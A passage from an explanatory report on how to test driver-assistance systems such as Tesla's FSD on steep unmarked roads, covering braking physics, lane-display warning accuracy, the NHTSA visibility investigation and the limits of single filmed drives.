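| Down 18 percent | 21 m | 8 m | 29 m | 27 km/h |

Climbing and descending the same road are therefore different tests. At a bend with 25 metres in view, a car going up at 30 km/h can stop with 10 metres to spare, while a car coming down at the same speed needs 4 metres more than it can see. DeMattia's article describes a Tesla Model 3 climbing the road, so it is weak evidence of how the car would handle the descent.

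The friction value of 0.35 is cautious because it lies just below the range measured on gravel with anti-lock brakes (ABS) on. For *ABS Performance on Gravel Roads*, Macnabb, Ribarits and colleagues braked hard from 50 km/h on a freshly graded gravel road in British Columbia. The vehicles averaged between 0.37 and 0.52 g with ABS on. With ABS off, they reached 0.59 to 0.66 g, because locked wheels plough into loose stones. In *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999) found that ABS lengthened stops on loose gravel by an average of 27.2 percent across nine vehicles.

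The lower range is still the right one to use, because a car braking into a mountain bend has to steer, and ABS keeps the wheels turning so that it can. Those vehicles date from the 1990s, and newer brakes may do better, although ABS was still always less effective on gravel than locked wheels when Bartlett and Wright (2010) tested four then-modern vehicles in *Braking on Dry Pavement and Gravel With and Without ABS*. In *Updating Side Friction Factors for Design of Unpaved Roads*, Shoop and Kestler (2015) report newer gravel friction values up to twice those in a US Forest Service handbook, which suggests that old design values tend to be too low.

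Small errors in the friction estimate matter much more downhill than uphill. If the true value is 0.30 instead of 0.35, the braking distance increases by less than a metre uphill, but from 21 to 29 metres downhill. Below 0.18, a car on the steepest part of the descent could not stop. Testers should therefore measure friction on the road itself on the day of the test. Macnabb and colleagues did this with motion sensors and a device on the bumper that fired a mark onto the ground when the brake light came on. They made at least three stops in each condition, and more if the results differed by over 10 percent.

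Test stops rarely start at exactly the intended speed. Forkenbrock and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the measured distance by the square of the ratio of intended to actual speed. Without that correction, a car that brakes from 32 km/h instead of 30 appears to need 14 percent more distance.

The distance in view is harder to measure. A surveyor can build a 3D model of the road and its banks, then draw straight lines from the height of the car's camera to find where the ground first blocks the view. Bauske and Fleig (2025), in *You Shall Not Pass*, use 3D map data in a similar way to warn drivers against overtaking on country roads. They list a range of up to 250 metres for car cameras, so on a mountain road the next bend will normally limit the view well before the camera does. They also caution that map data cannot account for a vehicle ahead that blocks the view. Nor can it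 account for dust, summer leaves or darkness, and in each of these cases the calculated margin is too generous.

### One lane, two directions

When two cars meet on a one-lane road, both need room to stop. Alberta Transportation's *Highway Geometric Design Guide* (2022) gives a minimum sight distance of 35 metres at 30 km/h on a two-lane gravel road and doubles it to 70 metres on a one-lane road. These distances are longer than those in the table above mainly because the guide allows drivers 2.5 seconds to react. At 30 km/h, the car covers 21 metres in that time, so stopping on the steep descent would take 42 metres in all.

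Doubling the car's own stopping distance works on level ground, but not on a steep slope, where one car is climbing and the other descending. At 30 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second, the climbing car needs 15 metres to stop and the descending car needs 29, or 44 together. If they first see each other from 40 metres apart, they collide, because the climbing car leaves only 25 metres for the descending one. On such a road, the stopping margin has to include the other car's stopping distance at a speed that local drivers use.

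If both cars stop, one still has to let the other through. To test how the system handles this, a second driver follows a script, for example by entering the narrow section first or waiting at a passing place. The tester records which car gave way, where it stopped, how close the cars came and how long both took to get clear. If the test car reversed, the tester should also record whether the system or the supervising driver reversed it.

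These results can easily be too favourable because human drivers are accommodating. If oncoming drivers always reverse when a car keeps coming, the system will have a perfect record without ever having given way. A car may also stop because its software could not find a path, which looks like giving way until the other driver waves it on and it doesn't move. The test script should therefore include a driver who refuses to reverse and one who yields and waits.

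Overtaking on a narrow road has the same ambiguity. On Lickskillet Road, the Tesla came up behind cyclists and followed them at a suitable distance until the crew took over to pass. DeMattia points out that most of the corners were blind and that the system may never have seen a good opening. Recording how much of the road ahead was visible while the car was following would help distinguish a justified wait from an inability to pass.

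### People and animals in view

The stopping margin is based on the assumption that the software detects an obstacle as soon as it comes into view. Nyberg and colleagues make the same assumption in their simulation. A real system may detect it later, so the tester also needs to measure the detection distance.

The car's display does not reliably show when the car recognizes the target, so the tester has to look for the first braking or steering that the car would not have done on an empty road. This requires a second run without the target, because the car may slow for a bend at the same place it would have slowed for a pedestrian.

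The tester should compare the car's distance from the dummy pedestrian when it first brakes with the braking distance alone, because the reaction time is already over by then. On the steep descent, a car that first brakes 25 metres from the dummy stops with about 4 metres to spare. If it first brakes at 18 metres, it is still travelling at about 11 km/h when it reaches the dummy. The tester should also record how far away the dummy was when it first came into view, because the car may have responded late only because the road hid the dummy.

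Detection distance is misleading when the car has no reason to respond. In DeMattia's account, the Tesla failed to recognise a pedestrian near the cyclists "until the last second", but the pedestrian was not in its path. A system that had noticed the pedestrian earlier might have driven on in the same way. A proper test puts a dummy in the car's path on a closed road and repeats the run with different targets, such as a child, a person in a dark jacket against rock, or a deer, although a stationary deer can't test whether the system predicts the animal's movement.

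### Smooth steering and late reactions

Engineers measure smoothness as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a car's sideways acceleration rises from zero to 2 m/s² in half a second, its average sideways jerk is 4 m/s³. On gravel, a sudden turn of the wheel can make the tires slide, so jerk matters for safety as well as comfort.

Jerk can also show that a car reacted late. The second planner tested by Nyberg and colleagues drove towards the crest normally until a safety check forced it to brake hard, whether or not there was a car beyond. The third slowed down early. Both could stop in time, but their speed and acceleration differed. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) describes a similar result at a simulated intersection. A car that ignored the possibility of hidden traffic had to brake hard, with higher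 jerk, and stopped 6.4 metres further on than in the other experiments.

A smooth ride is still poor evidence of safety. The planner that could not stop at the crest drove very smoothly as long as the road was empty, and braking hard for a child is right even though it produces high jerk. Potholes and washboard gravel also shake the motion sensor, so the tester should check each peak in its readings against the steering-angle signal to see whether the software or the road caused it.

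### Refusing to drive

Sometimes the right result is for the system not to drive. Before the test, the tester sets a limit, such as the distance at which a marker post disappears in fog, and then records whether the system will start in conditions beyond it. If conditions worsen past the limit during a run, the tester records how far the car continues and where it stops. Whether the system warns the driver is recorded separately. At Level 2, the manufacturer may leave the decision to stop entirely to the driver.

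A system that always refused would get a perfect score, so the tester also needs some runs in acceptable conditions and a measure of progress, such as the share of the route completed, which *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* also uses. Where the car stops matters too, because a stop just beyond a blind corner counts as a stop in the log, but the next driver could hit the car.

### What to record about the conditions

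The same car can produce different results on the same road, and nobody can tell why without a record of the conditions. DeMattia's article gives Lickskillet Road's gradient and describes its shoulders, guardrails and trees, but omits the software version, the car's hardware and the number of attempts.

The tester should record the exact software version, because an update can change how a car takes a bend from one day to the next. The tester should also record the car's hardware, since two cars with the same version may have different computers or cameras, and a maker may give older hardware a smaller neural network. The record should include the tyres and the load as well, because they affect braking.

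Map coverage can help on a blind bend, because a system with the road's shape in its map can slow down before the camera sees the curve. A vehicle in front can help even more, because the software may follow it instead of finding the road. The Fast Lane EV, the YouTube channel that filmed the Lickskillet drive, kept its recovery vehicle behind the Tesla for this reason. Tyre tracks from an earlier vehicle can provide some of the same help.

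The tester should record the time, the weather and the direction of the sun, because a bend that is easy in the morning may face into the glare in the evening. The tester should also record the condition of the surface, not just its type. AASHTO (1994), the American association of state highway officials, notes that friction depends on speed, tyre pressure and tread, the type and condition of the surface, and any moisture, mud, snow or ice. A shower between two runs could change the downhill braking distance by more than the difference between two cars.

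Earlier runs on the road can affect the result. Each pass deepens the wheel tracks, giving the software a clearer line to follow, but it may also loosen the gravel on the bends. The supervising driver learns where the car struggles and may hold a foot over the brake there. The maker may also have trained its network on recordings from that road, which is more likely if owners often film there. An outsider usually cannot find out whether it did, but can record how many times the team drove the road before the reported run and what happened each time.

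### Tuning to the test

The more measures a test uses, the more opportunities makers have to tune their software to them. Under Shen and colleagues' scoring rule, for instance, a maker could gain the steering points with a small, early movement of the wheel that does little to keep the car on the road. A maker that knows the test road could also adjust the software for each of its bends.

Tuning a car to score well on these measures can make it safer, as when a maker changes its software so that the car always stops within the distance it can see. Tuning is also limited because improving one measure can worsen another. Driving down the middle of the road increases the distance to the edge but reduces the gap to oncoming cars, and driving very slowly increases the stopping margin but reduces progress if the run has a time limit. Tuning does harm when a measure is a poor stand-in for safety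 or when the improvement applies only to the test road.

Unannounced roads deal with the second problem. The tester publishes the measures and limits but keeps the roads secret, choosing them at random after fixing the software version. The maker then has to improve the car's driving on that kind of road in general. The tester needs a well-defined pool to choose from, such as all public gravel roads steeper than 10 percent in a region. Wei and colleagues cite work that found that establishing the full set of situations a car may meet is the hardest part of testing, harder than sampling from it. Choosing a secret road because it looks dramatic would not establish that set.

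Keeping test roads secret makes results harder to compare, because one car may get an easier road than another. Testers can reduce this problem by driving all the cars on the same secret roads within a few days, and by keeping one public road to compare successive software versions. If a new version improves greatly on the public road but hardly at all on comparable secret ones, the maker has probably tuned it to the public road. Secret roads don't fix a bad measure, such as one that gives a car points even when it begins to steer too late.

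## Whether the system notices and warns that it cannot see the road

A driver warned that the cameras are failing can slow down and take hold of the wheel before the car makes a mistake. Without a warning, the driver has to notice the failure from the car's behaviour. Suppose fog hides the edge of the lane, 0.3 metres from the car's wheel, and the car starts drifting towards it at 0.2 metres per second. The driver has 1.5 seconds before the wheel reaches the edge. A warning three seconds before the drift began would have given the driver 4.5 seconds.

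To warn the driver that it cannot see the road, the software has to detect that its view has worsened. This is hard because the software may simply find no car in the image when dust hides a stopped car, which is the same result it would get from an empty road. A maker can add software that judges the quality of the view, but this software can also fail to warn when the view is bad or warn when it is good. Drivers who know that a car has such a warning have a reason to relax when it doesn't appear, so an unreliable warning may leave them less prepared than if the car had none.

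### Checking the lane display against two other signals

In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, researchers at Penn State and Stony Brook University measured how often one common warning fails to appear. Cars with lane keeping assist can show on the dashboard whether the system currently detects the lane. The researchers compared this display with the confidence of openpilot's vision software, which was viewing the same road at the same moment through a separate windscreen camera. They treated confidence below 0.5 as low. They also compared the display with whether the driver applied unusually strong force to the steering wheel within the next three seconds.

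The recordings came from the OpenLKA failure set, so they show mostly difficult driving. The researchers kept only the seconds when the display was active and the car was moving faster than about 11 km/h and not changing lanes. This left 39,800 seconds, or about 11 hours, from 13 models: eight from Toyota and Lexus, four from Hyundai and one from Honda. They excluded the Toyota Alphard because its display never changed. If that display really never warns, leaving it out makes Toyota's results look better than they are.

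Nobody can say for certain, second by second, whether the lane markings were clear enough for a camera to detect. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare several tests for a disease without a perfect test to check them against. They use a latent-class model, which estimates each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. The Penn State and Stony Brook team applied the same method, with hard-to-detect markings in place of the disease.

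Each of the three signals is either yes or no in any given second, so there are eight possible combinations. The model assumes that each signal has one probability of being yes in difficult seconds, when the markings are hard to detect, and another in all other seconds. Fitting the model means finding the probabilities, and the share of difficult seconds, that best reproduce how often each combination occurred. For example, a lost-lane report on the display combined with low openpilot confidence is strong evidence that a second is difficult, because openpilot's confidence is almost never low in other seconds.

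The method assumes that the signals make their errors independently, which the researchers cannot test with these data. The shares of the eight combinations must add up to 100 percent, so they provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (the share of difficult seconds and two error rates for each signal), so estimating them uses all seven numbers and leaves none to check the assumption. Two cameras facing the same glare probably fail together. When the researchers assumed various amounts of shared error, the estimated share of difficult seconds that the display reported fell from 47 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. The main estimate is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

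### What a driver would see in 1,000 seconds

The model estimates that the markings were hard to detect in 13 percent of the seconds. The display showed a lost lane in 47 percent of those seconds (its sensitivity) and a detected lane in 84 percent of the other seconds (its specificity).

In 1,000 seconds of such driving (just under 17 minutes), the markings are hard to detect for 130 seconds. The display shows the lane as lost for 61 of those seconds but not for the other 69. In the remaining 870 seconds the markings are good enough, but the display still shows the lane as lost for about 139 of them (16 percent). The table gives the same calculation for each make, using the model's rounded estimates.

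| In 1,000 seconds | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings hard to detect | 130 | 140 | 140 | 50 |
| Reported by the display | 61 | 64 | 62 | 40 |
| Silent | 69 | 76 | 78 | 10 |
| False reports | 139 | 215 | 95 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Across all cars, the display shows a lost lane for 200 seconds, but the road is difficult during only 61 of them. A driver who looks up each time will find visible lines about seven times out of ten. Most people would soon stop looking up and miss the 61 useful seconds too. *Silence Is Not Assurance* cites earlier research suggesting that drivers discount such alerts or switch the function off.

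When the display shows a detected lane, the markings are clear about 92 percent of the time. They are clear 87 percent of the time overall, so a detected lane lowers the chance of difficult markings only from 13 percent to 8 or 9 percent.

False reports would make up an even larger share of all reports on easy roads. If the markings were hard to detect in only 2 percent of seconds and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 seconds would include 9 correct reports and 157 false ones. A driver on a daily commute would have almost no reason to take the display seriously, and might keep ignoring it on a mountain road, where it matters more.

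Some of the 139 false reports may have been useful, however. The model's estimate of which seconds were difficult follows openpilot's confidence very closely, so openpilot serves almost as the reference. If a Toyota's own camera lost a line that openpilot still detected, the Toyota's display was right to report a lost lane, but the model counts the report as false. Similarly, if a car detected the lane in a second when openpilot had low confidence, the model would probably count the lack of a warning as silence. The study therefore measures how well the display tracks the visibility of the markings, judged largely by one other camera, rather than how well it reflects what the car's own software detected, because makers don't make that information available outside the system.

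### Half of the bad stretches pass without a report

A one-second gap in a long warning would hardly matter to a driver, so the researchers also looked at whole episodes in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. In half of these episodes, the display never indicated a lost lane. The share was 50 percent for Toyota and Lexus, 54 percent for Hyundai and 10 percent for Honda. This count compares only two of the signals and doesn't rely on the latent-class model.

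When the display did report an episode, it usually did so in the first second. This suggests that if a warning doesn't appear at once, it probably won't appear at all. Some of this promptness may be chance, though, because a display that reports a lost lane in a quarter of ordinary seconds, as Toyota's does, will often already be reporting a lost lane when an episode begins.

The makes also responded differently to the same kind of road. After the researchers adjusted for other conditions, Hyundai's display reported a lost lane in 14 percent of seconds on clear markings and 23 percent on faded ones. Honda's share rose from 5 to 9 percent. Toyota's fell from 31 to 21 percent, mainly because the display switched back to showing a detected lane sooner. The model of the car predicted what the display would show better than the lighting, the surface and the state of the lines did. A driver who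 has learned to read the display in one car may therefore misread it in another.

How long each report lasts also matters. A display that reports a lost lane for two seconds in every ten and one that does so for one minute in every five are both on 20 percent of the time, but a driver could easily dismiss the first and notice the second. Hyundai's reports of a lost lane lasted a median of 5 seconds on clear markings and 14 seconds on faded ones.

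Honda's results suggest that a display can catch most bad stretches without many false reports. They come from one model and about 74 minutes of driving, and the Honda drives contained fewer difficult seconds. The researchers caution that the cars drove different roads, so the results are not a fair ranking of the makes. Still, Honda's display missed 10 percent of episodes while the others missed 50 percent or more, and a gap that large is probably due in part to a difference in design.

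### What the cars did during the silence

A missing warning does little harm if the driver is already steering. From the force on the steering wheel, the researchers inferred that the driver was in control in 78 percent of the seconds when the warning was missing. Most of those seconds were in sharp turns, at a median speed of 29 km/h, where a driver would probably steer regardless of what the display showed.

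In the other 22 percent, about 48 seconds in each hour of driving, the lane keeping system was probably steering on its own while the display showed a detected lane. The researchers measured how much the car moved from side to side over the next three seconds, using the standard deviation of its position in the lane. The median was 12.2 centimetres in these cases, compared with 4.2 centimetres when the driver was also not in control but the display and openpilot agreed that the lane was visible. After adjusting for speed, the sharpness of the bend and the model of car, they estimated the difference at 5.4 centimetres, or about 60 percent.

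In a 2.5-metre lane, a shift of more than 50 centimetres can put a wheel over the edge. The car's position shifted that much within three seconds after 46 percent of these silent seconds, compared with 6 percent when the two systems agreed. On rural roads the figures were 64 and 12 percent, although the 64 percent is based on only 64 silent seconds.

Some of this movement may be measurement error. Openpilot also supplied the position measurements, which are noisier when its confidence is low, as it was in every silent second. This noise could make a steady car appear to wander. The researchers answer that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the measurements should be most reliable. This only partly answers the concern, because openpilot's confidence about the lane was still low in those seconds. The researchers propose repeating the measurement with high-precision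 positioning and a detailed map, which would show how much the car actually moved.

Drivers also showed little sign of acting on the display. Once the researchers accounted for the bend ahead, hard steering was no more common after a report of a lost lane. It was also no more common after silent seconds than after seconds in which both systems detected the lane, although the unadjusted rates were 27 percent and 6 percent. Drivers were apparently following the road rather than reacting to trouble they had noticed for themselves.

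All of this concerns lane keeping assist on roads with lines. On a gravel track, the same display would correctly show no lane the whole way, so the driver couldn't use it to judge whether the car can still follow the track. A system that drives on unmarked roads needs to warn the driver when its camera can't see well. Tesla has such a warning, and the US road-safety regulator is investigating whether it works.

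### FSD (Supervised) in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened case PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The agency learned of the crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance.

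On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Chakraborty (2026) notes that the agency has to complete this step before it can seek a recall. The upgrade does not mean that the agency has found a defect.

The case also shifted focus, largely to failures that the system doesn't warn about. In 2024 the agency described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new phase, describes it as a failure to detect that the system's view has degraded and to warn the driver.

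The document lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Its table shows two "injury incidents" but only one injury, without explaining the difference. The agency may have counted the fatal crash as an injury incident too, although it did not do so in 2024. Electrek (2026) also reports one death and one injury.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

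Dust on a gravel road could easily produce the same failure. Suppose a truck has stopped in its own dust and a car approaches from behind at 54 km/h with 30 metres of visibility. The car covers that distance in two seconds. If the warning comes only when the truck appears, the driver has at most two seconds to react, and less if the software takes time to recognise the truck. To be useful, the warning has to come as the dust thickens, before the truck is visible. Whether a driver could take over in two seconds is a separate question.

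### Tesla's update and the count of nine

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

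Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine known crashes. This could mean only that an earlier alert might have given the driver half a second more to brake, not that the crash would have been prevented. The other six crashes are more informative, because Tesla has little reason to understate how much its own update would have helped. Its analysis implies that most of the known crashes would probably have happened in the same way with the newer warning. The agency's concern covers both the original system and the updated one.

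Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that it had solved glare with a method it calls direct photon counting. According to the document NHTSA issued when it closed the preliminary evaluation in March 2026, Tesla claimed that the method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if it does, it may not help with fog or dust, which hide the road instead of dazzling the camera.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with the system engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) shows that in December 2025 NHTSA asked for data on 22 reported incidents, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers a further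 request about eight. Neither letter establishes that these incidents involved poor visibility, so they should not be added to the nine.

The crashes show that the warning can fail, but not how often. Calculating the failure rate would require knowing how many times cars with FSD engaged entered fog, dust or glare, and how often the system warned the driver in time. A drive on which the warning worked and the driver took over usually produces no crash report. The crashes also provide no information about false warnings. The lane display study counted both kinds of error but recorded no crashes.

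### What the agency asked for in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for much of the missing information. It requests the distance driven each month in each mode, including FSD and manual driving. For two versions of Tesla's detection software, it asks how many times the software correctly detected a bad view, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly gave no alarm. With those four counts, anyone could calculate the same kinds of error rates for FSD as for the lane displays. Like the lane display results, these rates would depend on the recordings Tesla used, because an easy set of foggy images would inflate the measured sensitivity.

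The letter also asks for the time from when fog or dust comes into view to when the software recognises the problem, from recognition to the driver alert, and from the alert to when the system switches off. These times matter as much as the counts, because software that recognised every dust cloud would still be of little help if it did so four seconds too late.

Another request concerns Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. Without the chime, a driver watching the road, as the system requires, is more likely to miss the alert than one looking at the screen. Tesla may have made the change because there were too many false alarms, which annoy drivers and teach them to ignore the chime. The agency asks Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. It separately asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and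 unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether the software then missed more real problems.

Tesla had already given the agency a document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the related messages, tests and reports. The agency's letter does not include the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, which can detect a vehicle through fog or dust that blocks a camera.

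The agency also lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla wrote on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's own manual warns that fog, snow and direct sun can degrade the system's performance. NHTSA had already told Tesla in 2025 that some of its statements implied the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring. A driver who believes such statements will probably assume that the system is working properly unless it gives a warning. According to the NHTSA letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

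The investigation covers only some kinds of poor visibility. It excludes conditions that a car's own equipment can handle, and the agency cites ordinary rain, which wipers clear, and darkness, which headlamps light. The agency might therefore not count a crash on an unlit track where the headlamps did not reach the edge of the road around a bend.

### Tesla's response

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond fully. On 5 August, Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day. *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026) sets 23 September as the new deadline for those eight. They include the crash records, the "Radar Saves Us" material, the full list of driver alerts and the changes meant to reduce false detections. The error counts and the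 reasons for removing the chime were still due in August.

The memo appears to be the agency's latest published step in the case. In October, after both deadlines had passed, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as ongoing and did not report Tesla's response.

The public may never see the most useful numbers. US law lets companies ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential, and Tesla has done so repeatedly in this case. *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (NHTSA, 2025) records that one request covered an entire response, so no public version exists. NHTSA could therefore learn how often the warning fails and act on it while owners and outside testers had only the crash descriptions.

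### Measuring a warning from outside

An outside tester can measure some of this without Tesla's data. The tester sets marker posts beside a closed gravel road, releases dust or waits for fog, and records the road, the dashboard and the cabin sound at the same time. The recording shows when the posts at a chosen distance disappeared from view and when the alert came, if it did. The driver should take over at a limit fixed beforehand, whether or not the system has given an alert.

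A delay in the warning matters even at low speed. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 25 metres in three seconds. If the driver can see 25 metres ahead on a bend when dust closes in, and the alert comes three seconds later, the car has already covered all the road the driver had seen.

The tester also needs long drives in clear conditions to count false alerts. Without these drives, a system that always showed a warning would get a perfect score in the dust. The tester should count alerts per hour as well as per difficult stretch, because drivers are less likely to believe an alert after many false ones. The tester should also record whether each alert made a sound, since a driver watching the road may miss one that appears only on the screen, even if it is correct and on time.

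## What one successful drive shows, and how many runs a claim needs

In August 2026, the crew of The Fast Lane EV let FSD (Supervised) drive a Tesla Model 3 up Lickskillet Road, a steep, mile-long dirt road in Colorado. According to DeMattia, the car judged the road's width well and stayed on the correct side all the way, even when oncoming vehicles came around corners. It had no lane lines, road signs or car in front to follow, but the road had clear shoulders.

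Although the car was late to recognize a pedestrian and the driver took over to pass some cyclists, DeMattia concludes that the drive proves "FSD could handle a pretty crappy road". That is true if it means the car got up the road once with a little help. Most readers will take it to mean that an owner can expect the same on similar roads, and that claim needs much more support.

### From one drive to "it can handle such roads"

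Someone who goes from the film to the general claim has to accept five things:

1. The software did the driving, without help from the person in the seat.
2. Nothing went wrong.
3. Other drives up the same road would go the same way.
4. Other steep dirt roads are similar enough to this one.
5. The software in an owner's car is the same as the software in the film.

The software did most of the driving on Lickskillet Road, but a person drove past the cyclists. In this one run, the car had no failures if failure means hitting something or leaving the road, but one if it means that a person had to take over to get past an obstacle. A viewer who picks the definition after watching the film can reach either result.

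The film doesn't show how other drives up the same road would go. On another day, the crew might have met mud, low sun or a truck in the narrowest bend. There is some reason to expect similar results on other roads with equally clear shoulders, because an end-to-end system can learn to use such cues anywhere. Owners have also filmed clean drives on other unmarked roads over several years. As early as 2020, Teslarati's *Tesla FSD beta impressively navigates unpaved, partially covered road with ease* described a Model 3 finding its way along hilly gravel roads in North Carolina. These films make it unlikely that the Lickskillet drive was a fluke. They don't show how the car would do on a track whose edge fades into grass, and owners may now have a different software version from any of those filmed.

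### What a single drive can settle

A single drive can show that a behaviour is possible. In September 2026, Jan Skočaj posted a clip of a Tesla on the Mangart road in Slovenia, which climbs to 2,055 metres and has steep drops and several tunnels. NDTV (2026) describes how the car met a Citroen SUV on a stretch too narrow for both, reversed to a wider spot, waited for the traffic to pass and drove on. This one clip is enough to show that the software can back up for an oncoming car.

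However, the clip is good evidence only if the driver didn't help the car. NDTV reports that the driver's hands were off the wheel and that there was no visible input, but doesn't mention the pedals. If the video doesn't show the driver's feet, the driver could have pressed the accelerator lightly when the car hesitated, which would have left the system on. A second camera in the footwell would show whether this happened.

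A single drive can also show that a failure exists. One night in February 2026, Daniel Milligan's Tesla turned right onto a boat ramp instead of continuing to his destination, a driveway about 15 metres away. Landymore (2026), in *FSD Tries to Drive Straight Into Lake*, reports that the car sped up towards the water until Milligan braked. The Daily Dot's *Tesla in “full self-driving” mode tries to drive former SpaceX engineer* gives its speed as about 16 km/h. The film proves that the car took the wrong turn and headed for the lake, but not that it would have driven in. Milligan wrote that he would have liked to see what it would have done.

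Milligan repeated the drive the next day, in the same direction and to the same destination, and the car passed the ramp without turning. Hill (2026) reports in *Tesla using FSD tries to drive its owner into a lake* that Milligan tried again that night, filming from inside the car, and reproduced the failure. Landymore and the Daily Dot both leave out this later drive, which makes the failure look like a one-off.

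Milligan guesses that the car could see the driveway or the lake better in daylight. This is plausible, but three runs are weak evidence for it. If the light made no difference and two of the three runs were going to fail anyway, the clean run would still be the daytime one a third of the time. Ten runs, five at night and five by day, would be far more convincing. If all the night runs failed and all the day runs were clean, the chance of getting that split by luck would be 1 in 252. In each run, the driver would brake at a line painted well short of the water.

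Neither kind of drive shows how often a car fails. Suppose three cars fail on 50, 10 and 1 percent of their runs up a mountain road. Their chances of one clean run are 50, 90 and 99 percent. A clean run is about twice as likely from the 1 percent car as from the 50 percent car, so it is modest evidence that a car that completes one does not usually fail. It is only 1.1 times as likely from the 1 percent car as from the 10 percent car, so the film hardly helps to tell those two apart. Yet someone who drives the road every day would notice the difference within a few weeks.

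Videos of failures don't show how often the system fails, either. If each of Tesla's 1.7 million paying FSD customers made one drive a day, and one drive in 10,000 contained a mistake as bad as the one at the boat ramp, there would be 170 such mistakes every day. A steady supply of alarming videos is therefore consistent with either a low or a high failure rate per drive.

### Which drives people film and share

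The comparison of the three cars assumes that viewers would have seen the film whatever happened in it. But an owner might keep trying until a run is clean and post only that one. If the car fails half the time, the owner has a 97 percent chance of a clean run within five attempts. Clean runs can also be overrepresented without anyone meaning to mislead. If twenty owners each try once with a car that fails nine times in ten, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one has a clean drive to share.

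There is no sign that The Fast Lane EV did this, and DeMattia's account includes the late recognition and the takeover, which a crew trying to make the car look good could have cut. But the account doesn't give the number of attempts, and viewers of the Mangart clip don't know it either. Skočaj's post calls the encounter "another intense situation". *Od strahu vam bo ritnici vleklo skupaj*, a report in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice, describes a Mangart clip by a user named Jan, presumably the same man, in which the car lets a single oncoming vehicle past. He may have had many more encounters on that road that he did not post.

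Editing removes more of the evidence. Zeb Hallock, who filmed the North Carolina drive, shared only about ten minutes of it. InsideEVs' *Tesla On FSD Handles Notoriously Twisty Road With No Intervention* covers a one-hour film by the YouTuber CGP Grey, whose Model 3 drove up and down an 18-kilometre road without any correction from him. Because the film is uncut, viewers can check the whole drive, but they still don't know whether he made other drives.

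Drivers also choose when to use the system. An owner who doubts it in fog will usually drive that stretch by hand, so the stretch never enters the record as a success or a failure. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety studies, acknowledges that traffic, weather, road surface and light could influence where and when drivers choose to use the system.

A company that stages a drive can choose the route and prepare the software for it. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* cites four former Tesla employees who said that staff spent long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards before public displays. They said Tesla could not do this on a broad scale. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. The employees' claim is about Tesla's own displays, such as the robotaxi pilot in Austin, and is not evidence that Tesla prepared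 for Lickskillet or Mangart.

Videos of failures are also selected. Fortune (2022) reports that the Dawn Project, a campaign group, published footage of Teslas running over child-sized dummies, allegedly with FSD on. A Tesla lawyer replied that the tests misrepresented the technology. Fans, many of whom owned Tesla shares, then tried to repeat the test with real children to prove the opposite, until YouTube's moderators intervened. Both sides set out to film a particular result. In ordinary driving, InsideEVs expects the public to hear about nearly all the failures but few of the crashes a system prevented, because a prevented crash is hard to prove.

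These biases skew the ratio of good to bad clips in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. The ratio therefore has no clear meaning, no matter how many clips there are.

### Clips as a source of test cases

Clips are much better at showing testers what to test. Owners drive on far more roads than any test team could visit, and they meet situations nobody would think to include in a test plan. In the boat ramp case, the car met a side turning just before its destination, with water at the end of the turning, in the dark. A tester can recreate these conditions on a closed site, using a painted stop line in place of the water, and then change one at a time. If the car still turns when the destination is 100 metres further on, the turning's closeness to the destination was not the cause.

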